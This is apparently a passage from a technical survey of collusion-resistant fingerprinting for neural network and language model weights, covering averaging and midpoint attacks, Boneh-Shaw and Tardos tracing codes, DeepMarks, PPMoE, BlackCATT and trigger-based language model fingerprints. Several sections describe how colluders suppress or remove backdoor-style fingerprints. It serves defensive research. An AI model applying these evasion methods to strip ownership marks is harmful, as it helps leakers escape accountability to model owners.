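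Fei and colleagues tried this with two copies of their own scheme, and also tried a power mean and taking whichever value has the larger magnitude. All three rules left each colluder with a bit accuracy of 74% to 77%. This is expected, because if the bits the two copies share survive, the two accuracies average about 75% however the differing bits turn out. The copies had a defence that ruins combined models, so the poor pictures in this test don't show how these rules would affect ordinary copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that plain marks did not resist averaging, and also tested combinations that take whole layers at random from different copies.

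The ±a marks in the example have a more serious weakness, because wherever two copies differ, the midpoint between the largest and smallest values is exactly the original weight. Ten colluders could use this to restore all but about 2,000 of the million marked weights. Adding noise no larger than the mark would then reduce each colluder's score to about 2, whereas the same noise after plain averaging would leave it close to 100. This attack needs far fewer copies than the limit of order √(N/log N) would suggest.

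*On the Vulnerability of Digital Fingerprinting Systems to Finite Alphabet Collusion Attacks* (2016) analyses an attack on marks that take only a finite set of values, and finds that it outperforms averaging, majority voting and minority voting. The 1998 guarantee does not cover such marks because it applies only to normally distributed ones. An owner who expects collusion should therefore vary the size of the changes as well as their signs, as Christ and colleagues do with the biases of a language model. The midpoint of several copies then no longer reveals the original.

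### Language models and larger coalitions

These measurements come from image generators, small image classifiers and audio systems. Newer work on marks in weights often uses models no larger than these. *ZK-Trace*, for example, tests every pair among ten recipients, but only with classifiers of CIFAR-10 images and of satellite navigation interference.

Most experiments on language models have not averaged several differently marked copies and then tried to identify the contributors from the weights. *EditMF* (2025) merges marked models of up to 7 billion weights with their clean counterparts, in proportions of 10%, 50% and 90%, but a leaker who has the clean model needs neither colluders nor the marked copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers colluders who run several models side by side and compare their answers, without averaging the weights.

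In theory, a larger model should favour the owner. If the mark covers a billion weights instead of a million, with the same a and σ, the score for one copy rises from 50 to about 1,580, and it would take 264 copies to push it below 6. Few developers give their weights to that many customers, let alone to that many who would collude. But this assumes that a billion small changes don't harm the model's quality, that the model still tolerates no more noise per weight than before, and that the owner spreads the mark across all those weights. The image schemes instead concentrate it in a few hundred numbers or read only 48 bits.

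Real colluders would also have options that these tests didn't give them. They could add noise only where their copies differ, or train the averaged model further on their own data. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues consider such follow-up attacks likely, but their experiments concentrate on combining the copies. Colluders may also have adapted their copies to different work, which would make the copies harder to compare and possibly harder to average. None of the studies described here measured how many copies of a large language model it takes to hide the colluders, or how much performance the model loses.

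## Codes that identify colluders from a combined copy

The random payloads in the averaging experiments were not designed to withstand collusion. An owner can resist collusion better by choosing all the payloads together, so that a combination of a few still identifies at least one contributor. Such a set is called a tracing code. Researchers first developed tracing codes for software, documents, music and films, and the theory starts from an assumption about what colluders can change.

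### The marking assumption

Boneh and Shaw observed in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (1998) that colluders can compare their copies, find the places where the marks differ and alter them. They can't find a mark that is the same in all their copies, so the marking assumption is that they leave it unchanged.

Suppose two colluders have the payloads 1100110 and 1110001. Both have a 1 in positions 1 and 2 and a 0 in position 4, so every copy they can make has those values too. They can freely choose the values in the other four positions, which gives them 16 possible strings.

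Even under this assumption, a fixed code can't always identify a colluder with certainty. For example, a third recipient might have the payload 0010111, and the leaked copy might contain 1110111. This string has the majority value of the three payloads at every position, so it agrees with any two of them wherever those two agree. Any pair of the three recipients could therefore have made it, and no recipient belongs to all three pairs. The same construction works for any three payloads. The owner must then either risk accusing an innocent recipient or let the colluders go. According to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), Boneh and Shaw concluded that the owner has to use secret random choices and accept a small probability of error.

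Averaged weights meet the marking assumption only approximately. A payload bit in a model is usually read from a weighted sum of many weights or the output of a trained decoder, rather than from one place in a file. With a weighted sum, as in DeepMarks, averaging gives each bit the mean of the colluders' scores, so the bits they share keep their full strength. But colluders can also add noise to the whole model or train it further without locating the mark, and either may flip a bit that all their copies share. Some trained decoders also misread shared bits after plain averaging, as the audio experiments showed.

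When colluders average their copies, the mean score where the copies differ shows roughly how many colluders had each value, which is more than the assumption guarantees the owner. DeepMarks makes little use of this information, but a recent scheme for language models depends on it.

### Codes from block designs

DeepMarks relies on the predictable effect of plain averaging at positions where the colluders' payloads differ. With its threshold of 0.85, a position counts as 1 only if nearly all of the average comes from copies with a 1 there. When a small coalition averages its copies equally, the recovered string therefore has a 1 where all the colluders have a 1, and a 0 everywhere else.

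Chen and colleagues choose payloads that make this string informative. Their small example has seven recipients:

| Recipient | Payload | Positions of the 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 0101101 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 0111010 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1001011 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1011100 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 1100110 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 1110001 | 4, 5, 6 |

(Both versions of the paper print recipient 4's payload as 1101011. This must be a slip, because it has only two 0s and would spoil the example that follows.)

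The payloads come from a (7,3,1) balanced incomplete block design. Each payload has 7 positions, of which 3 hold a 0. For any two positions, exactly 1 recipient has a 0 in both, so any two recipients both have a 0 in at most one position.

If recipients 6 and 7 average their copies, the scores for the seven positions are 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the owner recovers the string 1100000. Each of the other five recipients has a 0 in position 1 or 2, where the recovered string has a 1, so none of them can have contributed. Recipient 6 alone would have produced 1100110 and recipient 7 alone 1110001, so both must have contributed.

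By the same reasoning, any code of this kind whose payloads each have k zeros protects innocent recipients against up to k − 1 colluders. An innocent recipient shares at most one zero with each colluder, so k − 1 colluders can account for at most k − 1 of that recipient's zeros. The owner reads a 1 in at least one of the recipient's zero positions, which clears the recipient. With k colluders, this protection can fail. If recipients 1, 6 and 7 average their copies, their zeros cover all seven positions and the owner reads 0000000, which clears nobody.

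The code can identify colluders who contribute unequally to the average, although it may miss a very small contributor, because a position reads as 1 if the copies with a 0 there make up less than 7.5% of the average. The threshold matters more when there are many colluders. If one of K equal contributors has a 0, the score is 1 − 2/K, which is 0.6 for five colluders and 0.8 for ten. With 14 it is 0.857, which exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so the owner misreads the position as a 1. A code for large coalitions therefore needs a higher threshold and marks that the owner can write and read more precisely.

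The code also depends on the colluders averaging their copies. If they used some other method that turned the positions where the copies differ into 1s, they could produce a string like 1110111. Every payload has a zero somewhere that this string has a 1, so the owner would still not accuse an innocent recipient, but would not catch the colluders either.

### DeepMarks' collusion tests

The main test used a (31,6,1) code, which has 31 bits, 31 recipients and six zeros per payload. For each coalition size, Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 random sets of colluders in the 2018 paper and 1,000 in the 2019 version.

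With up to five colluders, the owner identified all of them and accused nobody else, as the argument above predicts. With more than five, the share of colluders identified fell until it levelled off at 19.35%, while false accusations increased. That share is 6/31, the same as the chance of catching a given colluder by naming six of the 31 recipients at random. This is probably because large coalitions produce a string of 31 zeros. Any six recipients who share a zero position can produce that string, and there are 31 such groups, so an owner who averages over all of them learns nothing about who was involved.

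The results were about the same for the two small image classifiers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is expected, because once the owner has read the bits correctly, identifying the colluders depends only on the code. The tests therefore confirm the code's combinatorics, but give much less evidence about what happens when people combine actual models.

The 2019 paper describes one actual case of averaging, in which three recipients averaged the marked layer of their CIFAR-10 classifiers and one of them put the result into their own copy. The owner identified all three, and the altered classifier's accuracy was 92.14%, slightly above the 92.03% of a marked copy. With separate marks of the kind Uchida and colleagues designed, and no tracing code, the detection rate was 3.84%.

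In further simulations, the limit stayed at five colluders after fine-tuning and after pruning up to 99% of the weights. The detection rate for small coalitions dropped sharply when colluders overwrote the marks by writing new ones into the same layer before averaging. Writing new marks into a different layer had no such effect.

A block design with v positions supports v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) recipients, so catching five colluders among 10,000 would take about 550 bits, if a suitable design exists. The layer in the DeepMarks example has 576 averages, and a payload of that length would fix almost all of them.

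### How a Tardos code works

Gábor Tardos removed the need to know how colluders choose among differing values. His codes, which he introduced in 2003 and described in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, require only the marking assumption. They work in four steps:

1. For each position, the owner draws a secret bias p, a number between 0 and 1. Values close to 0 or 1 are more likely than values in the middle. The exact density is 1/(π√(p(1−p))), with the most extreme values cut off.
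2. The owner draws each recipient's payload at random. At each position, the recipient gets a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.
3. After a leak, the owner reads the string in the leaked copy and gives every recipient a suspicion score. A match with the string raises the score and a mismatch lowers it. Rare values count for more than common ones.
4. The owner accuses every recipient whose score is above a threshold.

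Later researchers developed a symmetric version of the score, in which a recipient gains points if their bit matches the leaked copy's and loses the same number if it doesn't. The amount is √((1−p)/p) if the recipient has a 1 and √(p/(1−p)) if the recipient has a 0.

Suppose p = 0.1 at some position, so about one recipient in ten has a 1 there. If the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's payload is independent of the leaked string, so the change in their score has mean 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0 and standard deviation 1. After m positions, their total score therefore has mean zero and standard deviation √m.

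The colluders' scores behave differently because of the distribution of p. Where their payloads differ, the values they choose can raise some colluders' scores and lower others', but the expected effect on their total score is zero whatever they choose. Where all their payloads agree, they cannot change the value, and every colluder's score rises. The owner's evidence comes from these positions, which raise the coalition's total score by an average of 2/π, or about 0.64, per position in the whole code.

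This explains how long the code has to be. The average colluder's score is 2m/(πK), and at least one colluder scores that much or more. To keep the probability of accusing any of n recipients falsely below ε, the owner needs a threshold of about √(2m ln(n/ε)). Setting the two equal gives

m = (π²/2) · K² · ln(n/ε)

The derivation ignores chance variation in the colluders' average score, but this variation matters less in large coalitions. For large coalitions, *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) proves that a code of this length is enough, and *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) gives the corresponding threshold as πK ln(n/ε).

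### How many bits it takes

Suppose an owner has 10,000 recipients, wants to catch coalitions of up to five and accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of accusing anyone falsely. Then K² ln(n/ε) is 25 × ln(10,000,000), or about 403. Tardos's original construction multiplied this by 100, which gives a code of about 40,000 bits. The later constant of π²/2, or about 4.93, reduces the length to about 2,000 bits. The threshold is then about 253 points, or 5.7 standard deviations above an innocent recipient's expected score.

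The figure of 2,000 bits is an estimate, because the constant of 4.93 applies in the limit of large coalitions and five is not large. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* also proves that codes for smaller coalitions can be less than a quarter as long as Tardos's original ones. The guaranteed length for five colluders is therefore below about 10,000 bits.

The next table uses the same number of recipients and the same risk. The last column uses a constant of 2, which *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives as the lowest possible for large coalitions. In 2013, nobody knew of a practical construction that reached it.

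| Colluders | Constant 100 | Constant 4.93 | Constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,300 | 1,990 | 810 |
| 10 | 161,000 | 7,950 | 3,220 |
| 20 | 645,000 | 31,800 | 12,900 |

Doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long, while adding recipients lengthens it much less. Reducing the number of recipients from 10,000 to 100 shortens the 1,990-bit code only to about 1,420 bits.

Tardos proved that, for reasonable probabilities of error, any code that resists K colluders must have length at least on the order of K² ln(n/ε). His own codes already achieve this order, so later codes can improve only the constant factor. The earlier codes of Boneh and Shaw were roughly the square of his in length.

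All these lengths far exceed the 48 bits in the experiments with image generators. They also exceed the 550 bits of a comparable block design, which is shorter because it works only against averaging. DeepMarks could not write 2,000 independent values into a layer with 576 averages, so the owner would have to mark more layers or use a different method.

In the running example, if the owner divides a million marked weights among 2,000 bits, each bit gets 500 weights. Noise with σ = 0.02 then flips about 13% of the bits, including bits that all the colluders share. If a proportion q of the bits flip at random, the colluders' expected scores shrink by a factor of 1 − 2q, while the innocent recipients' scores vary as much as before. The code then has to be longer by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 1.2 for q = 5%, 1.8 for 13% and 4 for 25%. Dividing the same million weights among more bits would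 make each bit even less reliable. With four million marked weights, the same noise would flip only about 1.3% of 2,000 bits. These errors are more of a problem when the owner can't inspect the weights and has to trace the colluders through the model's outputs.

The owner can also shorten the code by accepting a higher risk of missing the colluders. According to *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, a distributor of content can often tolerate this risk because it can collect evidence from several leaked works over time. A model developer may have only one leaked file, so missing the colluders is a greater loss. The false-accusation risk of one in 1,000 covers the whole list of 10,000 recipients, so the risk for each recipient is about one in ten million.

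### A code for mixture-of-experts models

PPMoE, Liu and colleagues' scheme for merging ready-made LoRA corrections into each licensee's copy, applies a tracing code to language models. Collusion tests on language models are rare, but they ran theirs on five mixture-of-experts models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

In the standard version, a payload has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion payloads. The owner trains 64 corrections, one for every combination of position and symbol, and keeps a secret trigger for each position. When a prompt begins with a position's trigger, the correction makes the router in a middle layer select a particular expert. Each of the four symbols has its own expert, so the router's choice shows which symbol the copy contains at that position. Additional penalties during training keep the model's behaviour close to normal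 when there is no trigger.

To make a copy, the owner picks the 16 corrections that encode the licensee's payload and adds them to the attention weights. Every other step in training the corrections activates a complete random payload, because the small side effects of 16 corrections trained only in isolation can add up and change the router's choice. When Liu and colleagues left this out, they could read only 25 of 50 payloads without error.

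Training the corrections took 1.3 hours for OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a single graphics processor. Making another copy then took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds, respectively, on a desktop computer. Marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. Some losses were larger. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on the reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

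The owner can read the payload in three ways:

- **From the routing.** The owner runs triggered prompts through the suspect model and checks which experts the router selects.
- **From the weights.** The owner subtracts the original weights and calculates how much of each of the 64 corrections the difference contains. Before doing so, the owner undoes any reordering or rescaling by comparing the suspect model with the original.
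- **From the outputs.** The owner compares the suspect model's answers to triggered prompts with those that differently marked copies would be likely to give.

In unaltered copies, the first two methods recovered every symbol and the third recovered at least 98.8%. Reading the weights showed almost unambiguously which corrections were in the copy, with a coefficient above 0.9998 for each one present and about 0.0001 for each of the others.

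### Counting symbols in an average

The owner can also use these coefficients to trace colluders. If five licensees average their copies, and three of them have symbol 0 at some position while the other two have symbols 1 and 3, the coefficients for symbols 0 to 3 are 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The owner looks for groups of licensees whose payloads would give the observed proportions at every position. If several groups fit, the owner can safely accuse only licensees who belong to all of them.

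Liu and colleagues draw the payloads in the style of Tardos, with a random bias for each position, but they don't use his suspicion scores, so his length law doesn't apply to their results. Each payload has sixteen symbols with four possible values each, or 32 bits, far fewer than the 2,000 in the earlier calculation. The payloads can still identify five colluders among 10,000 licensees because the owner learns more from each position than a single value. At each position, five colluders can divide among the four values in 56 ways.

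The table shows how large a coalition can be before tracing fails. Each column is a code, described by its number of symbols and positions. The first figure in a cell is the largest coalition in which the owner identified all the colluders in every trial, and the second is the largest in which the owner identified at least one. Liu and colleagues tested 13 coalition sizes between 2 and 100, so the true limits may lie between those sizes.

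| Licensees | 4 symbols, 8 positions | 4 symbols, 16 positions | 4 symbols, 32 positions | 16 symbols, 8 positions | 16 symbols, 12 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 8 | 20 / 30 | 64 / 100 | 64 / 100 | 64 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 / 3 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 50 / 64 |
| 10,000 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 20 |

With the shortest code, which has eight positions, two colluders can produce at most 100 million patterns of proportions. Ten thousand licensees form about 50 million possible pairs. With that many pairs, some will almost certainly produce the same pattern, so the owner can't always tell which pair is responsible. Such coincidences are rarer with fewer licensees, longer codes or more symbols.

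The largest figures are less impressive than they look because a coalition of 100 among 100 licensees includes everybody, which leaves no innocent licensee to accuse. The results for 10,000 licensees are more informative, and identifying 20 colluders among that many would be enough for most developers.

All five models gave identical results, which suggests that the limits come from the code rather than the model, as they did in DeepMarks. But the calculation works only if the owner can measure the proportions accurately. With 20 colluders, the proportions are multiples of 0.05, so an error of more than 0.025 can change the count. In the experiment, the colluders took a plain average of their copies and the owner read the fingerprint from the weights. It did not test colluders who add noise to the average or use the differences between their copies to decide what to change.

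Unequal shares might help the owner. If two colluders contribute 60% and 40%, every coefficient of 0.6 belongs to the first and every coefficient of 0.4 to the second, so the owner could read both payloads separately. The method of counting equal contributors would need some adjustment to do this.

Like the invariant-based scheme, this one relies on the original weights staying secret, although the test models are public. A single leaker who recognised the base model could subtract its weights from their own copy to isolate the corrections.

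### Fine-tuning the marked language models

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of further training on single copies. In the first, the attacker did not know how the mark worked and trained all the attention weights and routers on ordinary text. After 300 steps, the owner could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the routing. In the second, the attacker knew the method but not the triggers or the chosen experts, and trained the routers to avoid experts that might carry the mark. The owner could still read every symbol from the routing. After both attacks, the owner could also read every symbol from the outputs.

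This is a good result for a short adaptation, but 300 steps of two texts each is only 600 texts. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained their marked models for 1,000 steps, and Gloaguen and colleagues continued for up to 2,500. The second attacker also had to guess the triggers, while MEraser removed other trigger-based marks without guessing any.

A different attack shows why the owner should try to obtain the weights. When Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in each marked layer, perplexity changed by at most 2.1%, but the owner could read only 69% to 77% of the symbols from the routing. The owner could still read all of them from the weights, because the corrections remained in the attention layers after the experts they pointed to were removed. Tracing a coalition relies on reading the weights, but the fine-tuning figures are for the routing and the outputs, and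 the tests did not include colluders who average their copies and then train the result further.

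## Tracing colluders when only the model's outputs can be seen

A leaker can sell access to a model through a web service without publishing the weights. The owner can then only send inputs to the service and study the outputs. If the outputs show that the service runs a stolen model, the owner might be able to demand the weights, but Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that the owner can't rely on getting them. Ideally, the outputs alone would identify at least one colluder.

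### A payload made of answers

The owner trains each copy to give its own set of answers to a list of secret triggers. A handwritten-digit classifier can give ten answers, so each trigger can encode one of ten symbols in the copy's payload. One recipient's copy might classify the first three triggers as 7, 2 and 2, and another's as 7, 0 and 5. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, took these answers from a Tardos code. They knew of no earlier black-box scheme that could trace colluders.

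An earlier approach gave each recipient separate triggers. Six correct answers in a row happen by chance once in a million tries, so six queries are enough to test one recipient, but testing 100 recipients takes 600. If all the copies share the same triggers, each answer gives evidence about every recipient. With this approach, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed 18 queries on average to find a single leaker among 100. The owner updates every recipient's suspicion score after each answer and stops once one score is high enough, which keeps the remaining triggers secret.

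### Why merged copies give unexpected answers

When colluders average their weights, the owner can predict the effect on a fingerprint in the weights, because reading it requires only weighted sums. The effect on an answer is much harder to predict, because many neurons pass on a positive input unchanged but turn a negative one into zero. For example, a trigger might produce an input of 4 at a neuron in one copy and −6 at the same neuron in another. The outputs are 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. But if the copies differ only in the weights leading into this neuron, the averaged copy has an input of −1 and an output of 0. It loses the response that the first copy had learned, and later layers can distort the result further.

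The merged model may therefore give an answer that none of the colluders' copies would give. This violates the marking assumption, on which Tardos codes depend. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured how often this happened in a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on the MNIST digits. They made 100 copies, taught them 1,000 triggers and averaged the weights of the copies in random coalitions. In some tests they then trained the merged model for ten more passes over held-out data, or set 80% of its convolutional weights to zero.

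| Share of triggers that violate the marking assumption | No further change | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Random answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 90% |
| Two colluders | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% | 81% |
| Six colluders | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% | 53% |

The last column assumes that all ten labels are equally common. It shows that the same violation rate means a greater loss of tracing information in a larger coalition, because six colluders have more labels between them than two and even a random answer often matches one. After pruning, the six-colluder models had lost more of their tracing information than a comparison of violation rates with the two-colluder models suggests.

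Enough useful answers still remained for the owner to identify at least one colluder in every trial, including 2,500 random coalitions of six, with and without fine-tuning or pruning. Classification accuracy was 97.46%, compared with 97.64% for an unmarked model.

The same copies also had a fingerprint in the weights of one layer, with a separate secret direction for each recipient. The owner divides each recipient's score by the overall length of the reading, so K equal contributors should each score 1/√K, or about 0.41 for six. After using the model's answers to catch one colluder and obtain the weights file, the owner could use these scores to find the others.

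Tracing from the answers failed when the copies started training from different initial weights. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suspect that such copies memorise the triggers through features too different to survive averaging. A developer who marks copies of one finished model avoids this problem. Patterns of random noise worked best as triggers. When the triggers were ordinary images of digits, merged models tended to classify them correctly instead of giving a colluder's secret answer.

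### Copies that learn from one another

In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals with patient records, train a model together without pooling their data. A central server, called the aggregator, sends each participant a copy of the model. Some or all participants train their copies on their own data and return the changes to the weights. The aggregator averages these changes, applies them to every copy and begins another round. Every participant therefore has a working copy long before training ends, and any of them can leak it.

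The aggregator can fingerprint the copies between rounds, but the fingerprints interfere with one another because each participant computes its changes on a marked copy and the aggregator passes those changes to everyone else. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) studied this effect in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* with 100 participants, using the same small network, MNIST and 1,000 triggers.

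Each copy still learned its secret answers almost perfectly, but lost them when merged with other copies. When two participants averaged their copies, the owner failed to identify either of them in 497 of 500 trials. With six participants, the owner missed all of them in every trial. Even a leaker acting alone escaped identification in 84% of trials after fine-tuning and 72% after pruning. High trigger accuracy in an unaltered copy is therefore poor evidence that the fingerprint can identify a leaker after an attack.

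This is probably because the shared changes keep disturbing the neurons that matter most for recognising digits, so the triggers end up depending on a few weak neurons that the ordinary task hardly uses. To make the triggers depend on more neurons, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used dropout, randomly switching off a fifth of the neurons in each layer while the copy learned its triggers. With dropout, the owner found a colluder in every trial. When six colluders had also pruned 80% of the merged model, this took 97 queries on average, or 140 if the aggregator saved computation by refreshing the fingerprints less often. The weight-based fingerprints survived even without dropout, and identified all six colluders after pruning.

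*Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, a follow-up by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, extended the tests to ten colluders. Before each marking step, the aggregator shrank the weights that seemed least relevant to the ordinary task, so that the triggers would rely on the more relevant ones. This generally reduced the number of queries, although one version helped less after fine-tuning. The tests still used the same network and digits, and dropout later proved insufficient for larger networks.

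Other black-box schemes for federated learning leave collusion out of their threat model. *EmbTracker* gives each participant a secret trigger word by replacing one entry in the language model's table of word embeddings, and explicitly assumes that participants do not collude. Two colluding participants could compare their copies from the same round and see which words had different entries. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) confines each participant's mark to a dedicated region of the weights. The copies are otherwise the same, so comparing them would expose that region. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues consider this design inherently vulnerable.

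### Rehearsing collusion in BlackCATT

BlackCATT, the scheme that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues published in February 2026, prepares the copies for averaging while they learn their triggers. The aggregator has every copy, so it can simulate collusion. For each copy j, it picks five others, averages j with each of them in turn and checks the merged model's answers. The penalty for copy j is

L = CE(j's answers, copy j) + 0.1 · Σ min[CE(j's answers, merged copy), CE(m's answers, merged copy)]

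where m runs over the five partners and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the wrong answer. The first term teaches copy j its own payload. The second teaches the merged copy to answer like one of its two contributors. It takes the smaller of the two penalties because either contributor will do for tracing, so the training can favour whichever answers the merged copy already leans towards.

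After each round, BlackCATT's aggregator also alters the trigger images slightly in the direction that most reduces the total penalty. Smaller differences between copies are then enough to produce different answers, and the fingerprints interfere less with the ordinary task.

Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using statistics of the training data, have a further problem. As the marked copies drift apart, one copy's changes stop suiting the others and can make them worse. To prevent this, the aggregator keeps the copies' features alike except on the triggers. It runs every copy on 500 pictures of paintings, unrelated to the task, and penalises differences between each copy's response and the average of all the copies. The pictures need no labels, so the aggregator doesn't need data from the participants.

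The tests used two larger networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten. They normally involved 20 participants and 250 triggers. Plain marking failed when just two participants averaged their copies. With BlackCATT, the owner identified a colluder in every trial with two colluders. With five, the owner missed all of them in 54% of trials for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but in none for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Part of the difference may be because a trigger with 100 possible answers distinguishes participants more finely than one with ten. In most cases, the scheme worked as well when colluders took whole layers at random from their copies, although it had been prepared only for averaging.

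Colluders could make tracing harder by pruning the merged model and training it for five passes over all their data. Larger coalitions gained more from this because they had more data. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Heavier pruning hid the colluders better but reduced accuracy more.

Leaking an early copy was an easier way to escape. After 250 of 1,500 rounds, VGG16 had already reached an accuracy of 86.5%, only 1.1 points below its final level. If two participants averaged their copies at that stage, the final triggers never identified either of them, and the triggers from round 250 missed both in 63% of trials. For ResNet18, the final triggers missed both in 72% of trials, but those from round 250 did so in only 8%. Keeping old versions of the triggers would thus help more with ResNet18 than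 with VGG16. The aggregator can also adjust the triggers five times per round instead of once, which reduced the ResNet18 figure from 72% to 43% but lowered the highest accuracy by one percentage point. A developer who distributes only finished copies would not have this problem.

Adjusting the triggers weakens the guarantee against false accusations, because the formula assumes that triggers and answers are independent. No false accusations occurred at the intended limit of one in a million, but the experiments were too small to confirm such a low rate. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a limit of 10%. After real leaks, they accused an innocent participant at most 4.2% of the time. When they queried 250 unrelated models, they accused someone in 8.4% of cases. The formula seems to hold approximately, at least for lenient thresholds and up to 60 participants.

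Tuning the code to expect majority voting worked well on MNIST, but in some VGG16 tests it repeatedly implicated certain innocent participants. This happened when colluders had pruned the merged model heavily and then retrained it, which removed most of the fingerprint and left the model's ordinary bias toward certain answers. The final scheme uses a more cautious setting.

### Random subsets of questions for language models

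BlackCATT works only with classifiers, whose answers come from a fixed list. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* adapts shared triggers to text. The owner creates M secret question-answer pairs and independently includes each pair in each copy with probability p. When asked a secret question, the copies that have its pair give the secret answer, and the others respond normally.

A "question" is the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, 16 tokens long, and the answer is usually a single token. To choose the answer, the owner ranks the unmarked model's possible next tokens by probability, excludes the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. The chosen token is uncommon enough to be recognisable but plausible enough that learning it barely changes the model. The designers wrote 24,576 pairs into the 8-billion-parameter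 model Llama 3.1 without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. With 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset.

To trace a suspect model, the owner asks it all M questions. Each time the model gives a secret answer, every recipient whose copy includes that question-answer pair gets one point. The owner accuses the recipient with the highest score.

The collusion test had 2,048 recipients, coalitions of three and p = 0.243. Colluders ran their copies side by side and could compare the answers before replying. Detection was nearly perfect once M exceeded 2,048, which puts about 500 pairs in each copy. The test was probably a simulation, because it needs only the lists of pairs and a rule for combining answers, and the designers do not describe training 2,048 language models. The result is therefore good evidence about the code but weak evidence about how reliably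 real copies give their secret answers.

A calculation shows why the code works. With M = 2,048, the three colluders share about 29 pairs (0.243³ × 2,048), which they cannot detect by comparing answers because all their copies agree. For each way of answering, the next table gives the expected scores and the gap between them in standard deviations of an innocent recipient's score.

| How the colluders answer | Secret answers given | Each colluder's score | Innocent recipient's score | Gap |
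|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the majority | 304 | 212 | 74 | 18.5 |
| Refuse if the copies disagree | 29 | 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| With the minority | 885 | 315 | 215 | 7.8 |
| Best mixture | 217 | 92 | 53 | 6.2 |

In the best mixture, the colluders give more secret answers than they have to. Besides the 29 they have in common, they give about 188 that appear in only one of their copies, divided evenly among the three. Each of these adds a point to only one colluder's score, but also to the scores of about a quarter of the innocent recipients. Still, the colluders score far above the highest of the 2,045 innocent recipients, whose top score by chance is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With only 512 pairs, the colluders would be just 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and an innocent recipient could easily come first.

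### Which attacks the proof covers

The proof requires one thing of the colluders: if all their copies give the same answer, they must give it too. It then covers every rule for choosing among differing answers, including all four in the table. For a coalition of up to K among N recipients, the owner identifies at least one colluder with probability at least 1 − δ if M is of the order of

2^K · K^(K+1) · ln(N/δ)

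The number of pairs needed grows only slightly with more recipients but steeply with more colluders, because the pairs that all the colluders share become rare. By this formula, protecting against four colluders takes about 25 times as many pairs as protecting against three, and protecting against five takes about 770 times as many. The designers reply that large coalitions are uneconomical, since each answer costs K times as much when K copies are run.

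That is reasonable for colluders who compare answers, but not for those who average their copies' weights, because the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy. The proof does not cover averaging. The closest experiment merged one marked copy with the unmarked base model. It found that 74% of 1,024 pairs survived when the two models contributed equally, and 12% survived when the marked copy contributed 20%. Secret answers shared by most of the colluders would therefore probably survive averaging, making it resemble majority voting, which is the easiest strategy to trace. Nobody has tested this with several marked copies.

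An owner could probably reduce the number of pairs by varying p from one pair to the next. The condition on unanimous answers is a form of the marking assumption, so a Tardos code should work here, and its length needs to grow only in proportion to K². For five colluders among 2,048 recipients and a one in 1,000 risk of a false accusation, the formula for large coalitions gives about 1,800 pairs, half of them in each copy. The owner would need more if some pairs were forgotten.

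Colluders can avoid meeting the proof's condition by adding an unmarked model to the group, because its answers will usually differ from the secret ones. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining language models in this general way can suppress trigger-based fingerprints while keeping the combined system useful.

A single leaker may be able to evade tracing without colluding. In tests by Nasery and colleagues, some of whom also designed this scheme, a service that altered its model's outputs stopped every secret answer from identifying the model. The service can suppress these answers without knowing the questions, because a model is unusually confident about answers it has memorised. The proof also doesn't cover training that targets memorised answers, as in MEraser, and the designers leave the combination of fine-tuning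 and collusion to future work.

### Queries and used-up secrets

Two thousand short questions in ordinary English cost little to send and are hard to tell apart from customers' requests. BlackCATT needs at most 250 queries, but its triggers look like random noise, so an operator who became suspicious could refuse to classify them. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues started from natural pictures instead, tracing became less efficient and the classifier slightly less accurate.

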